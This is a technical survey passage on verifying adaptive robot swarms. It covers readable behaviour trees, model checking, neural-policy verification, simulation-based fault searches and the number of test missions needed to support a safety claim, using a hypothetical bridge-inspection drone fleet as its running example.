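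For a swarm that adapts while operating, the module list could serve as an adaptation bound. The robots could recombine approved modules but not write new ones. The trees in the experiment by Ligot and colleagues have at most four branches, each with one condition and one behaviour. Ignoring the modules' internal settings, that gives 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million, trees with four branches. Nobody would read them all, but a computer could simulate each one. It couldn't simulate every version of EvoStick's network, whose 50 weights can take any value between −5 and 5. However, the bound excludes some good solutions. In one of the two missions, these trees couldn't match the more complex solutions that state machines allowed.

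### Trees that evolve on the robots

In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) used simulation to evolve a behaviour tree for foraging, then ran it on 25 kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating. The tree's score fell from 0.075 in simulation to 0.058 on the robots. The tree was small enough to work through by hand, and the team found a branch that could never succeed because it required a robot to get 59 mm closer to the nest within half a second. A kilobot covers about 4 mm in that time, so a reader who knows its speed can find the fault without running a test.

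The team penalised size to keep the trees small, partly because kilobots have little memory. They say larger trees might have foraged better but would have been harder to analyse.

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues moved the evolution onto the robots themselves. Nine robots had to push a frisbee towards one end of an arena measuring 2 by 1.5 metres. They did this as follows:

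1. Each robot kept 256 candidate trees and tested them in an onboard simulation of the whole swarm.
2. It kept the best, and altered or recombined some of the others.
3. It broadcast its best tree to the other robots, which could adopt it.
4. Every two minutes, each robot switched to the best tree it had.

The score was the frisbee's speed in the right direction as a fraction of a robot's top speed. After 16 minutes, the average score over 20 runs was 0.21 in simulation and 0.085 in the arena. The arena score was lower in 19 of the 20 runs, which is hard to explain by chance, although Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in only two runs and attributed the other differences to sampling error. In four runs, the frisbee moved the wrong way on average during the last two minutes.

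The team then examined a tree from one of the best runs. It had 134 nodes, too many for most readers to follow, so they used a program to remove the parts that had no effect, which left nine nodes. To check the program, they simulated nine robots with the long tree and then with the short one, and treated any difference in the recorded movements as an error. The short tree has two main behaviours. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot steers mostly by compass. Otherwise, it circles anticlockwise until it sees the frisbee and turns towards it. Once the team understood this, they improved the tree by hand and raised its performance by another 10%.

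In Robohub's *Robots can now learn to swarm on the go* (2019), Winfield said that humans can understand how this system makes decisions. This is fair for the one tree the team studied, but nobody could read the trees fast enough to approve each change as the swarm runs. Each robot ran seven controllers in 16 minutes, so a reviewer would have had up to 63 trees to read across the nine robots, or about one every 15 seconds. In practice, people would read the modules and the evolution procedure beforehand and leave the individual trees to automatic checks.

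### Automatic checks on learned rules

Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, combined learning with checks of this kind. Each robot's policy is a table. For everything the robot can sense, such as the number of robots nearby, the table lists the probability of each action. The framework fills in the table in three steps:

1. From 500 simulations of robots with random policies, it trains a neural network to estimate the group's score from what the individual robots sense. This identifies "desired" local states, such as having at least one neighbour when the task is to gather.
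2. From the same simulations, it estimates how likely a robot is to move from one local state to another, through its own action or through a change around it.
3. It chooses the table that makes robots most likely to reach the desired states.

The robots run only the table, so a reviewer doesn't have to understand the network to see what a robot will do.

The estimates from step 2 also make it possible to search for deadlocks, where the swarm stops changing before it reaches its goal, and livelocks, where it keeps changing but never gets there. Coppola and colleagues look for both from the viewpoint of a single robot, because a whole swarm soon has too many possible states to check.

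The search flagged possible faults in two of four simulated tasks. In one gathering task, robots with one to four neighbours stayed where they were, so the swarm could settle into small clusters. In the foraging task, a robot stayed in the nest if it registered the largest fall in the food supply that it could measure. If every robot stayed in at once, the swarm would never recover. Someone reading the table could have noticed this rule but might have missed what would happen if all the robots followed it together.

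The other two tasks passed, even though the same estimates showed that small clusters were much more likely than large ones. Passing means the swarm can reach its goal, but doing so may still be unlikely or slow. Coppola and colleagues also warn that the search may miss some deadlocks and livelocks. Exhaustive model checking is more thorough but needs much more computation. All these checks concern whether the swarm completes its task, so a swarm could pass them and still have collisions.

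The team also let simulated robots update their estimates and tables during the run. Performance improved as they did so, and in one of the two tasks it clearly improved faster when the robots pooled their experience. But a changed table can fail a check that the old one passed. Coppola and colleagues suggest setting a minimum probability for every action, so that no action disappears from the table. This would be an unusually precise adaptation bound, and easy to enforce on board. The bridge drones would need exceptions, because a minimum probability for "move towards the nearest drone" would guarantee that a drone sometimes moved towards another that was 1.1 metres away.

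### One readable rule, several group behaviours

Robots that turn one way when they see another robot, and the other way when they don't, have about the most readable policy possible. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated such robots at different speeds and turning rates. Some combinations produced a stable rotating circle, and others an ellipse, separate groups or colliding clusters, so a reviewer could not tell from the rule alone whether the robots would collide. When they tried nine combinations on real robots, five gave the result that the simulation had predicted.

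Jones and colleagues likewise pointed out that understanding their foraging tree does not make the swarm's emergent behaviour predictable. In the frisbee experiment, for example, a single robot running the nine-node tree often pushes the frisbee in a circle, but two robots side by side correct each other and keep it moving in roughly the right direction. No node in the tree describes this cooperation, and the team found it by simulating one robot and then two.

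In two experiments, collision avoidance helped the robots do their task as well as keeping them apart. Jones and colleagues placed a fixed avoidance behaviour above every evolved tree. When two robots pushed the frisbee together, this behaviour kept turning them away from each other, which helped steer the frisbee. In one of Coppola and colleagues' gathering tasks, the robots received a constant command to move forward and couldn't choose to stop, but they learned to come to rest by pressing against the repulsion that was meant to keep them apart.

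In both experiments, optimisation led the robots to use avoidance behaviour as a routine part of their task, whereas a certifier might approve it on the assumption that robots will seldom need it. If the bridge drones learned to hold their position by relying on the 1.5-metre rule, they would spend much of their time near the limit, and a later change to the rule would also change how they inspect the bridge. A certifier could see this in records of how often the avoidance branch was active, but not by reading the tree.

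### Where networks do better, and rules extracted from them

The networks that lost to AutoMoDe were small, and their designers evolved them with only noise and varied starting positions to protect against overfitting. Hasselmann and colleagues think that standard techniques for limiting a network could narrow the gap. Their results provide little evidence about larger networks trained by newer methods.

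Even small neural networks sometimes did well. In one task of the 2014 experiment, the robots had to cover as much ground as possible while staying connected. On the real robots, EvoStick's networks and the researchers who built controllers from AutoMoDe's modules did best, ahead of AutoMoDe itself and the freely written code. AutoMoDe probably did worse than the networks because of its search algorithm, since people using the same modules matched them.

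Networks have a clearer advantage in continuous control, where a short list of behaviours describes the job poorly. In strong wind, the frozen network on O'Connell and colleagues' drone helped it stay an average of 1.4 cm closer to its path than the best established adaptive controller did. No "if" rule about wind would replace that network. Designers can also combine networks with readable rules. Jones and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks carry out individual behaviours and a hand-written state machine chooses between them. A reviewer could read the state machine to see when a drone starts to make room, but would need flight tests to learn how well it does so.

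Another way to combine them is to train a network and then extract readable rules that imitate it. *Designing robot swarms* (2024) cites related research from 2022 on extracting understandable controllers from video of swarms. The benefit to a certifier depends on whether the robots run the extracted rules or the original network. The extracted rules need their own tests and may perform worse than the network. If the robots run the network instead, the rules describe a different controller, and their value to the certifier depends on how closely the two agree.

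Close agreement between the extracted rules and the network may not be enough. Suppose they match in 99.9% of decisions, and each of the 20 bridge drones makes ten decisions a second. The fleet makes 200 decisions a second, so every five seconds, on average, one drone does something that the rules don't describe. Jones and colleagues could require identical behaviour from their long and short trees because both were exact programs, but rules that approximate a network will rarely meet that standard. A developer would have to find out when the disagreements occur and whether any happen close to another drone. If the network keeps learning in service, someone also has to repeat the extraction and comparison after each change.

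## Mathematical proofs about swarm behaviour

Coppola and colleagues searched for deadlocks from the viewpoint of a single robot because a whole swarm has too many possible states. In model checking, researchers try to analyse the whole swarm anyway. A program called a model checker takes a mathematical description of everything the robots can do and either shows that a stated property holds in every case or returns a sequence of steps that breaks it. A proof applies to real robots only if they move, communicate and keep time as described.

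### A proof about two drones

Suppose two of the bridge drones, A and B, work along a row of three bays. A state is a full description of the system at one moment. Here it consists of the bay each drone is in, so (1, 3) means A is in bay 1 and B is in bay 3. There are 3 × 3 = 9 states. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another. At each step, a drone may stay in its bay or move into an empty neighbouring one.

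The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and F means "now or at some later time". "G not (A and B in the same bay)" means drones A and B never share a bay. "G F (A in bay 2)" means A keeps returning to bay 2, however long the mission lasts.

The model checker starts at (1, 3) and follows every transition. If the drones move at the same time, it finds a fault in the first step, because both detect that bay 2 is empty and both enter it. If they take turns, the search reaches only (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), each with either A or B next to move. Every transition from these six states leads to a state already visited, so the search stops, which proves that the drones never share a bay when they take turns.

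The other property, that A will make progress, fails because A may stay in bay 1 for ever. The model allows this because it doesn't specify how a drone chooses between staying and moving. For the same reason, the proof against collisions covers any policy for making that choice, even one that changes in flight.

### Robots that have to stay in touch

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, which other researchers had already tested on real robots. The algorithm keeps a swarm together using short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and counts its neighbours. If the number falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself.

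The team put the robots on a grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot has 25 possible squares, four directions and two modes (driving normally or trying to get back), which makes 200 states. Each extra robot multiplies the number of joint states by 200.

| Robots | Joint states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 million |
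| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 20 | about 10<sup>46</sup> |

This growth is called state explosion. When the robots moved at the same time, a check took less than a second for two robots. For three, it took up to an hour on the smallest grid and longer on a larger one.

The property required every robot to be connected again and again, written "G F connected". For two robots, whether it held depended on timing. If they took turns, or if one could take several steps before the other moved, the model checker found runs in which they lost contact for good. If they moved at the same time, the property held on every grid the team tried. Dixon and colleagues had expected independent timing to be the most realistic model, but they chose simultaneous movement because the real robots travel at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step. That is a good reason for those robots,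 but a slower radio could undermine it even if the algorithm stayed the same.

With three robots, the property failed even when they moved at the same time. In one counterexample, two robots drive north together and the third drives south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows, but it never catches up because all three move at the same speed. The other two don't go back for it, since each still has one neighbour and α is 1. Doubling the radio range or raising α to 2 did not fix the problem.

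The algorithm's designer had already described this weakness, which appears when a single link connects part of a swarm to the rest. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a simulator. They also proved that counterexamples of this kind carry over to larger grids, but gave no such proof for the cases where the property held. The property also has a gap, because four robots could satisfy it by splitting into two pairs that never meet again.

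In *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon (2015) adds that the analysis ignored radio errors near the limit of the radio's range. Dixon presents verification as a supplement to experiments and simulation.

Using symmetry can reduce the number of states. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) did this for the alpha algorithm by describing the robots' positions relative to a reference instead of by their squares on the grid. If the reference is one robot's position and direction, this reduces the number of states on a 5 × 5 grid by at most a factor of 25 × 4 = 100, but adding one more robot multiplies the number by 200.

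### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, avoided most of this growth by recording only how many robots are in each state, instead of tracking individual robots. Each of their foraging robots is in one of five states: searching, grabbing food, carrying it home, returning without food or resting. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the model moves two of them to "grabbing" and leaves 18 searching.

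Counting only how many robots are in each state, and ignoring how long each has been there, 100 robots can be divided among five states in about 4.6 million ways. Tracking each robot individually would give 5<sup>100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>69</sup>, joint states.

Konur and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, to analyse one scenario in which food became scarcer over time. They proved that swarms of 100 to 500 robots, starting with 2 million units of energy, never fell below 1.9 million during the modelled period.

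Another scenario resembles the adaptive foraging described earlier. A resting robot goes out with probability

(λD − H) / N

where D is the number of robots that have just delivered food, H is the number that have just come home with nothing, N is the size of the swarm and λ is a fixed setting. If λ is 1 and, out of 100 robots, 30 have just delivered food and 10 have come home with nothing, the probability is 20%. The team let λ range from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.01, with 100 to 200 robots. PRISM gave a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots would be searching at any time after the first 2,000 seconds.

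A certifier who sees only a single probability for a whole range of settings can miss a bad setting within it. PRISM can also calculate the lowest probability over the range, which would be more useful to the certifier.

The counting model has no map and leaves out collision avoidance, so it can't express the 1-metre rule. It also rounds fractions of robots to whole numbers, which matters more in a small fleet. If a fault has a 2% chance of affecting each of 20 drones at every step, the expected number of new faults per step is 0.4. The model would round this to zero, so the fault would never occur in the model. Probabilistic model checking has other uses for drones. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) applied it to a swarm of flying vehicles whose algorithm imitates foraging ants.

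### Results for every swarm size

A proof about ten robots may not hold for eleven. Parameterised verification is the attempt to prove that a result holds for any number of robots. No method can solve this problem in all cases, but some methods work for particular kinds of swarm.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, returned to the alpha algorithm. Their method follows a few robots individually. For all the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot, so the model stays the same size however many robots there are. If a property holds in this simplified model, it holds for every swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the simplified model may allow behaviour that no real swarm could produce.

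The method then looks for a cutoff, a swarm size whose result also holds for every larger swarm. For the alpha algorithm, it found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. The connection property fails for three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm. Checking one size at a time could not have shown this. The check took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and it ran out of time for seven. However, some swarms have no cutoff, and the search for one may never end.

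*Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, examines the Beta algorithm, an improved version of alpha. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours can still detect the lost robot, and turns back if too few can. The property to be verified is that every robot knows the whole swarm will eventually be connected and remain so. Here the method always finishes, and it calculates a number of robots above which the answer can't change, which is 16 for this property. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that a model checker would return "false" for 16 robots, though they don't report running one. It follows that no swarm of 16 or more robots is certain to settle into one lasting cluster.

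The four studies made these assumptions:

| Study | Robots | Timing | Communication | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, alpha | 2 or 3 | Several kinds; the property held only for two robots moving at the same time | Perfect within one or two squares | Wrap-around grids from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 |
| Konur and colleagues, foraging | 100 to 500 | Equal time steps | No messages; some rules use counts for the whole swarm | None |
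| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, alpha | Any number | All move at the same time | Perfect within one square | 5 × 5 wrap-around grid, no collision avoidance |
| Kouvaros and Lomuscio, Beta | 16 or more | All move at the same time | Perfect within one square | 5 × 5 wrap-around grid |

Both results that apply to every swarm size are disproofs, so they can help a designer but can't support an approval. They also keep the area at 25 squares as the swarm grows, whereas an operator with more drones would probably inspect a longer bridge. All four studies assume that the robots follow identical rules. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their framework could handle a limited number of robot types, which might be enough for a fleet with two software versions. It would be much harder to apply to 20 drones that have each learned something different.

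### Keeping a proof valid when the policy changes

A developer can try to prove the property for every policy that the adaptation bounds allow. The most direct way is to make the adjustable setting part of each robot's state. If each robot in the alpha model had a setting with 20 possible values, it would have 4,000 states instead of 200, and three robots would have 64 billion joint states instead of 8 million. Without bounds on the setting, the model checker would have infinitely many states to search.

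Konur and colleagues needed little computation to cover 151 values of λ because all the robots shared the same value. Drones that adapt separately can each have different settings. If 20 drones have three possible spacings each, there are 3.5 billion joint settings. Counting how many drones use each spacing reduces these to 231, but the counts don't show which drones are next to each other, and the 1-metre rule depends on that.

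Continuous ranges can be harder still. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* analyses robots that each have a clock and flash when it reaches a threshold. When one robot flashes, the others move their clocks forward. With exact starting values for the clocks, the analysis proved in under four minutes that 280 robots would end up flashing together. When each clock could start anywhere in a range equal to 1% of the full cycle, the analysis still worked for two robots but did not finish within a minute for three. These ranges covered starting values rather than settings that the robots adapt, but the results suggest that a little uncertainty in each robot can make a proof harder than adding hundreds of robots does.

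For a neural network, the bounds would apply to the weights. Take the simple network from the previous section, with its fault corrected by a larger first weight. The drone's speed away from its neighbour is now

2.4c − 0.9w − 0.8b − 0.6u

When the neighbour is at the closest distance on the scale, c is 1. In the worst case, the other three inputs are also 1, which gives 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1. The drone therefore moves away at this distance, whatever the wind, the battery level or the remaining work.

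If the drone can change each weight by up to e while it learns, the worst case becomes 0.1 − 4e, so the proof holds only if e is less than 0.025, or about 1% of the largest weight. To allow more learning, a developer has to start with a network that has more margin. This kind of proof therefore limits how much the swarm can adapt, and it also takes computing time.

Another option is to repeat the proof after each change. This allows wider adaptation, but each drone has to keep its old policy until the check finishes. When Dixon and colleagues changed α or the radio range, the number of states stayed the same, but they had to rerun the check, which could take an hour or more for three robots. If each of the 20 drones changed a setting once an hour, the fleet would change 20 times during an hour-long check. The computer in that study is now very old, but a faster one doesn't help much because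 each extra robot multiplies the work by 200.

A failed check also needs interpretation. Dixon and colleagues studied each counterexample by hand to decide whether the fault was in the algorithm or in the model, and they say this can't be fully automated. A swarm in service could simply reject any change that doesn't pass. This is safe as long as the old policy still suits the conditions, but the swarm would also reject some good changes.

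The developer can also limit the proof to a fixed safety layer that the learning policy can't alter. In the three-bay example, this layer requires drones to take turns and never enter an occupied bay. The proof stays valid however the drones learn to choose their moves, so the developer has to repeat it only if the layer or its assumptions change. Proofs for real collision filters use the same idea but must also account for distances, speeds and delays.

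This is usually the easiest way to keep a proof valid, but it gives the narrowest result. If a third drone joined the other two, every bay would be full and none of them could ever move. The layer would still prevent every collision, but the drones wouldn't inspect the bridge. The proof also assumes that a drone can tell whether a bay is empty. If the drones learn to fly where their position sensors work badly, the proof no longer applies, even though the layer hasn't changed.

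### How far proofs reach for neural policies and teams

The calculation with four weights covers a single decision. A safety case usually needs a result about a whole flight, in which each decision affects the next situation the network faces. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to get such a result without dividing the world into squares.

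Reachability analysis calculates every situation the robot could get into from a given set of starting situations, and checks that none of them is unsafe. In practice it overestimates what the robot could reach, and the errors can build up from step to step until it flags dangers that don't exist. Some versions pass whole sets of values through a neural network. Researchers have mostly demonstrated these on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

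The alternative is to find a barrier function, a formula whose value is negative in safe situations and can never rise above zero as the robot moves. This takes less computation but proves narrower properties, such as staying within a safe region. Developers often train a second network to act as the barrier, and then have to check that it meets both conditions.

Many of the tools accept only fairly small networks of a simple type, while the most capable robot policies increasingly use larger and more complicated ones. Manganaris and colleagues report early work on checking these more complicated networks. Five months later, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) still called the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to using learned policies in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

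Work on teams is less advanced. According to Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), methods for teams with neural components turn questions about behaviour over a limited period into optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* extends parameterised verification to any number of identical robots that use a neural network to perceive their surroundings and ordinary code to choose their actions. This division would suit a certifier, who could read the code, but the method excludes robots that learn how to act.

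*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers several neural agents with memory, operating in an uncertain environment without a time limit. Memory matters for adaptation because it lets a network with frozen weights behave differently after different experiences. A proof that treats the memory as part of the state covers those differences, but not changes to the weights.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study the case closest to the bridge drones. They trained neural policies for teams of five to seven drones, extracted decision trees that imitate the policies, and checked 18 temporal properties of the trees. The trees satisfied 16 of them, including all five safety limits. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. If the 0.3% applies to a single mission, an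 operator flying ten missions a day could expect a collision about once a month.

The proof applies to the trees. Farooq and Iqbal tested whether the results carry over to the original networks but did not prove it.

Manganaris and colleagues suggest dividing the problem with contracts, in which each robot guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others keep to theirs. One of the bridge drones might guarantee to stop within 30 centimetres, and the proof for the fleet would use only that guarantee. The drone could then learn new ways to inspect the bridge without invalidating the proof for the other 19. Nobody has yet applied such contracts to learned policies at the scale needed for practical use. But they would make one of the earlier problems easier to manage, because checking a single drone could reveal that it had learned to brake later and could no longer stop within 30 centimetres.

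## Simulation, automated search for failures and the number of trials

The proofs described so far left out wind, sensor noise and most of the physics of flight. A simulator can include all of this, but each run covers only one course of events. Testers therefore have to decide how far to trust the simulator and how many runs are enough.

### One swarm examined at four levels

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, examined a version of the cloakroom swarm from *AERoS* with a formal model, two simulators and real robots. They call this a corroborative approach because each method is meant to back up the others. Five robots wander at random around a square arena 3.7 metres wide, looking for three carriers to take to a deposit zone along one wall. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time may enter the amber strip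 around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the deposit zone for more than 10 seconds, which means none in a swarm of five.

| Level | Runs of 200 seconds | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | 1,000 | Simple physics, perfect object detection; carriers vanish on delivery |
| High-fidelity simulation | 10 | Gravity, friction and collisions; same code as the real robots |
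| Real robots | 5 | External cameras record positions, with gaps of up to 23 seconds |
| Formal model | None of its own | About 55 properties, with data from both simulators |

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at all four levels, but by different amounts. In the formal model built from low-fidelity data, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of the 200 seconds. The average was 46 seconds in the high-fidelity simulation and 73 seconds with the real robots. Two or more robots were in the amber strip for 11 seconds in the high-fidelity simulation and 44 seconds in reality. If the rule had allowed 20 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed based on 1,000 low-fidelity simulations but failed based on five real trials.

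Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movement and to small simulator errors that add up during a run. They think more trials might narrow the gap but say physical trials cost too much to check this. They tested only the fire-exit rule on real robots, so their evidence about robots standing still comes from the low-fidelity simulation.

The formal model also showed that the low-fidelity robots spent more time avoiding things than working, which could lead to a livelock. The engineers who built the model noticed that the simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

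### Why agreement can mislead

The formal model takes its probabilities from the simulators, so agreement between them mostly confirms that the team transferred the data correctly. The high-fidelity simulator and the real robots run the same code and would share any mistake in it. Every level also uses the same small arena, without people collecting their coats.

Suppose three methods each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of serious faults. But if half of each method's misses come from one assumption that all three share, they all miss about 5%, or 50 times as many. For the bridge drones, the shared assumption might be that a drone's rotors don't disturb the air around its neighbours.

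This matters most when every method indicates that the swarm is safe. In the cloakroom, cameras recorded the real robots breaking the rule, so no simulator is needed to confirm the failure. Five trials without a violation would have been much harder to interpret.

Vega and colleagues' simulator was often wrong about real robots, but they consider mass trials with real robots impractical. They therefore use the cheap simulator only to choose which physical experiments to run. A certifier could use a simulator in the same way, to decide what to test in a limited number of flights.

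### Searching for failures automatically

Random simulations mostly reproduce ordinary conditions, and a serious fault may need an unusual combination. Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, noted that people often consider swarms dependable although there is little evidence that they all are, and proposed evolving the test environment to expose faults. For the bridge drones, an automated search might go like this:

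1. Choose a scenario, such as steady wind and spacing of 1.5 metres, and simulate the mission.
2. Score how near it came to failure. If the smallest gap was 1.4 metres, the margin over the 1-metre rule is 0.4 metres.
3. Alter the scenario. With a gust at one end of the line, the margin falls to 0.15 metres, so the search keeps the gust.
4. Repeat. With the gust and a short radio delay, the margin is −0.03 metres, and the search has found a failure.

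The choice of score makes a large difference. Testers of ordinary software often favour tests that reach new parts of the code. Jung, Ahad and colleagues explain in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* that this works badly for robots, which repeat the same loop so often that a few tests reach most of the code without showing much of the behaviour. Their tool disturbs a simulated mission, estimates how strongly each drone's movements depend on each influence around it, and favours scenarios in which this pattern of dependence is new.

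Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) score the margin to failure more directly in *RSFuzz*, using limits on distance, speed, acceleration and cohesion, plus a requirement to keep moving towards the goal. In tests on three swarm algorithms, their tool was on average about 18% more effective and 38% more efficient than the best existing one, and they reproduced some of the faults on real drones. However, their score is an average over all the drones, so it may still look safe when 18 of the bridge drones have plenty of room and two are about to collide. The smallest gap in the fleet would be a better guide for the 1-metre rule.

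### What the searches found

Jung and colleagues ran their tool for 24 hours on each of four published swarm algorithms. They counted a mission as failed if a drone in the swarm crashed or the mission took more than about twice its usual time. They found 42 faults, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. These were among them:

- When a drone was far from the group, the pull back towards the group could outweigh the push away from a wall, so the drone flew into the wall.
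- The swarm assigned a task to a drone that had crashed, then waited indefinitely for it to finish.
- A drone avoiding an obstacle chose a new path without checking whether that path was clear.
- The swarm judged its position by the average of all its members, so it could leave a straggler behind and get stuck.

The repairs for these four took between 2 and 10 lines of code each. Every repair worked on its own, but in one algorithm two of them conflicted. One made the swarm wait for slow drones, and the other made drones react more strongly to obstacles. With all its repairs, this algorithm had no further crashes, but the swarm still got stuck or ran late in 104 test runs. The team had to weaken some of the new settings, after which another 24 hours of searching found no failures.

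An adaptive swarm could run into the same trouble without any programmer making a mistake. Suppose the bridge drones learn to wait for stragglers one week and to keep further from the piers the next. Each change may pass when tested separately with the original behaviour, but the two together may still stop the fleet. The search therefore has to run on the whole updated policy after each change.

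Searching for failures in simulation also requires code that runs. Jung and colleagues started with 44 papers and 29 public code repositories. Only 17 of the papers provided source code. Of the 46 algorithms the team obtained from those papers and the repositories, 20 were incomplete or would not run. The team rejected another 22 because the robots did not really cooperate or the program could not accept outside objects, which left four.

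Later tools have found faults in how swarms handle bad position data. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports five design flaws in two collision-avoidance algorithms, after tests in two simulators and on small drones. A single false value could push robots off course or make them collide. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) covers simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones with position errors of 5 or 10 metres. Its search succeeded in 28% to 100% of cases, depending on the set-up, and tended to succeed more often with larger swarms. One likely reason is that the number of possible collisions between two objects rises from 15 with five drones and one obstacle to 120 with 15 drones and one obstacle.

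Automated searches also raise false alarms. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes an audit of PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for single drones. The audit tool flagged 428 possible faults, of which manual checking confirmed 105. In one, some commands skipped the check that keeps a drone out of restricted areas. Every drone in a swarm that runs on such an autopilot would have the same fault.

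To estimate a failure rate, testers have to draw missions at random from the conditions the fleet will meet and count how many fail. The search results above don't provide that rate. A search looks for failures on purpose, so the share of its runs that fail is a poor guide to ordinary missions. A search that finds no failures in 24 hours doesn't measure the remaining risk either.

### Three thousand missions for one policy

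Suppose the bridge operator wants to show that the fleet breaks the 1-metre rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of N missions in a row without a failure would be 0.999<sup>N</sup>. The tester chooses N so that this chance is at most 5%:

0.999<sup>N</sup> ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 failure-free missions are therefore enough for the claim "at 95% confidence". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this phrase means a system with a worse failure rate than the one claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safe enough, which an assessor can say only by starting from an explicit judgement of how likely each failure rate was before the test.

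A target of one failure per 1,000 missions is not strict, since an operator flying ten missions a day would expect a failure every 100 days at that rate. Testing against it takes 3,000 missions without a failure, or 1,000 hours at 20 minutes a mission. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 missions in total to support the same claim, and with two failures about 6,300.

Tests of real swarms are far smaller. Five trials without a failure in the cloakroom would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Phillips and colleagues carried out 140 outdoor flights in six deployments, which is a lot for this field. If all 140 had been independent and free of failures, they would have supported a failure rate below about 2%. But flights in the same deployment are likely to share equipment and weather. If only the six deployments count as independent, the limit rises to 39%.

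### A hundred policies

If the fleet changes its policy 100 times and the operator wants the same assurance for each policy, testing each one at 95% confidence is not enough. Each test gives an unsafe policy up to a 5% chance of passing, so if all 100 policies were just bad enough to fail the requirement, at least one would almost certainly pass its test.

To keep the total chance of wrongly passing any policy at 5%, the tester can divide the allowance equally, which gives each policy 0.05%:

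N ≥ ln 0.0005 / ln 0.999 ≈ 7,600

That makes 760,000 missions for 100 policies, or about 29 years of continuous flying at 20 minutes a mission. Each policy needs only about two and a half times as many missions as before, so most of the increase comes from repeating the trials for each policy.

Good policies would also often fail this test. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has only a 47% chance of completing 7,600 missions without a failure. The developer would have to reject about half of these policies or test them longer.

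A thousand computers simulating at the speed of real flight would finish the required number of trials in less than two weeks. The result would then depend on the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real behavior, and extra runs don't reduce an error that every run shares.

The operator could also test the learning procedure instead of each policy. The tester would start the swarm afresh 3,000 times in simulation, let it adapt each time, and pick one mission at random from each history. If none of these missions fails, the failure rate averaged over the policies is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This takes far fewer trials than testing each policy, but an average can hide a dangerous policy. If 99 policies never fail and one fails in 1 mission out of 20, the average is 1 in 2,000. The procedure then meets the target, but the fleet's failure rate is 50 times the target whenever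 it uses that one policy.

### When missions are not independent

All these figures assume that missions are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, because failures often cluster. Inputs that cause a failure may arrive one after another, as they might for the bridge drones in a gusty week.

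Salako and Zhao describe clustering with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If x is the overall failure rate, the chance of N clean missions is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))<sup>N − 1</sup>

When λ equals x, the missions are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)<sup>N</sup>. Suppose the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 but λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of ten on average. The chance of 2,995 clean missions is then 74%, compared with 5% for independent missions. The tester would need about 30,000 missions to bring that chance down to 5%.

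*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor who suspects that failures are clustered may sometimes be less confident in the software after a test with no failures than after a test with a few. This is because a long run without failures can be a sign that failures are clustered and that the test fell between clusters.

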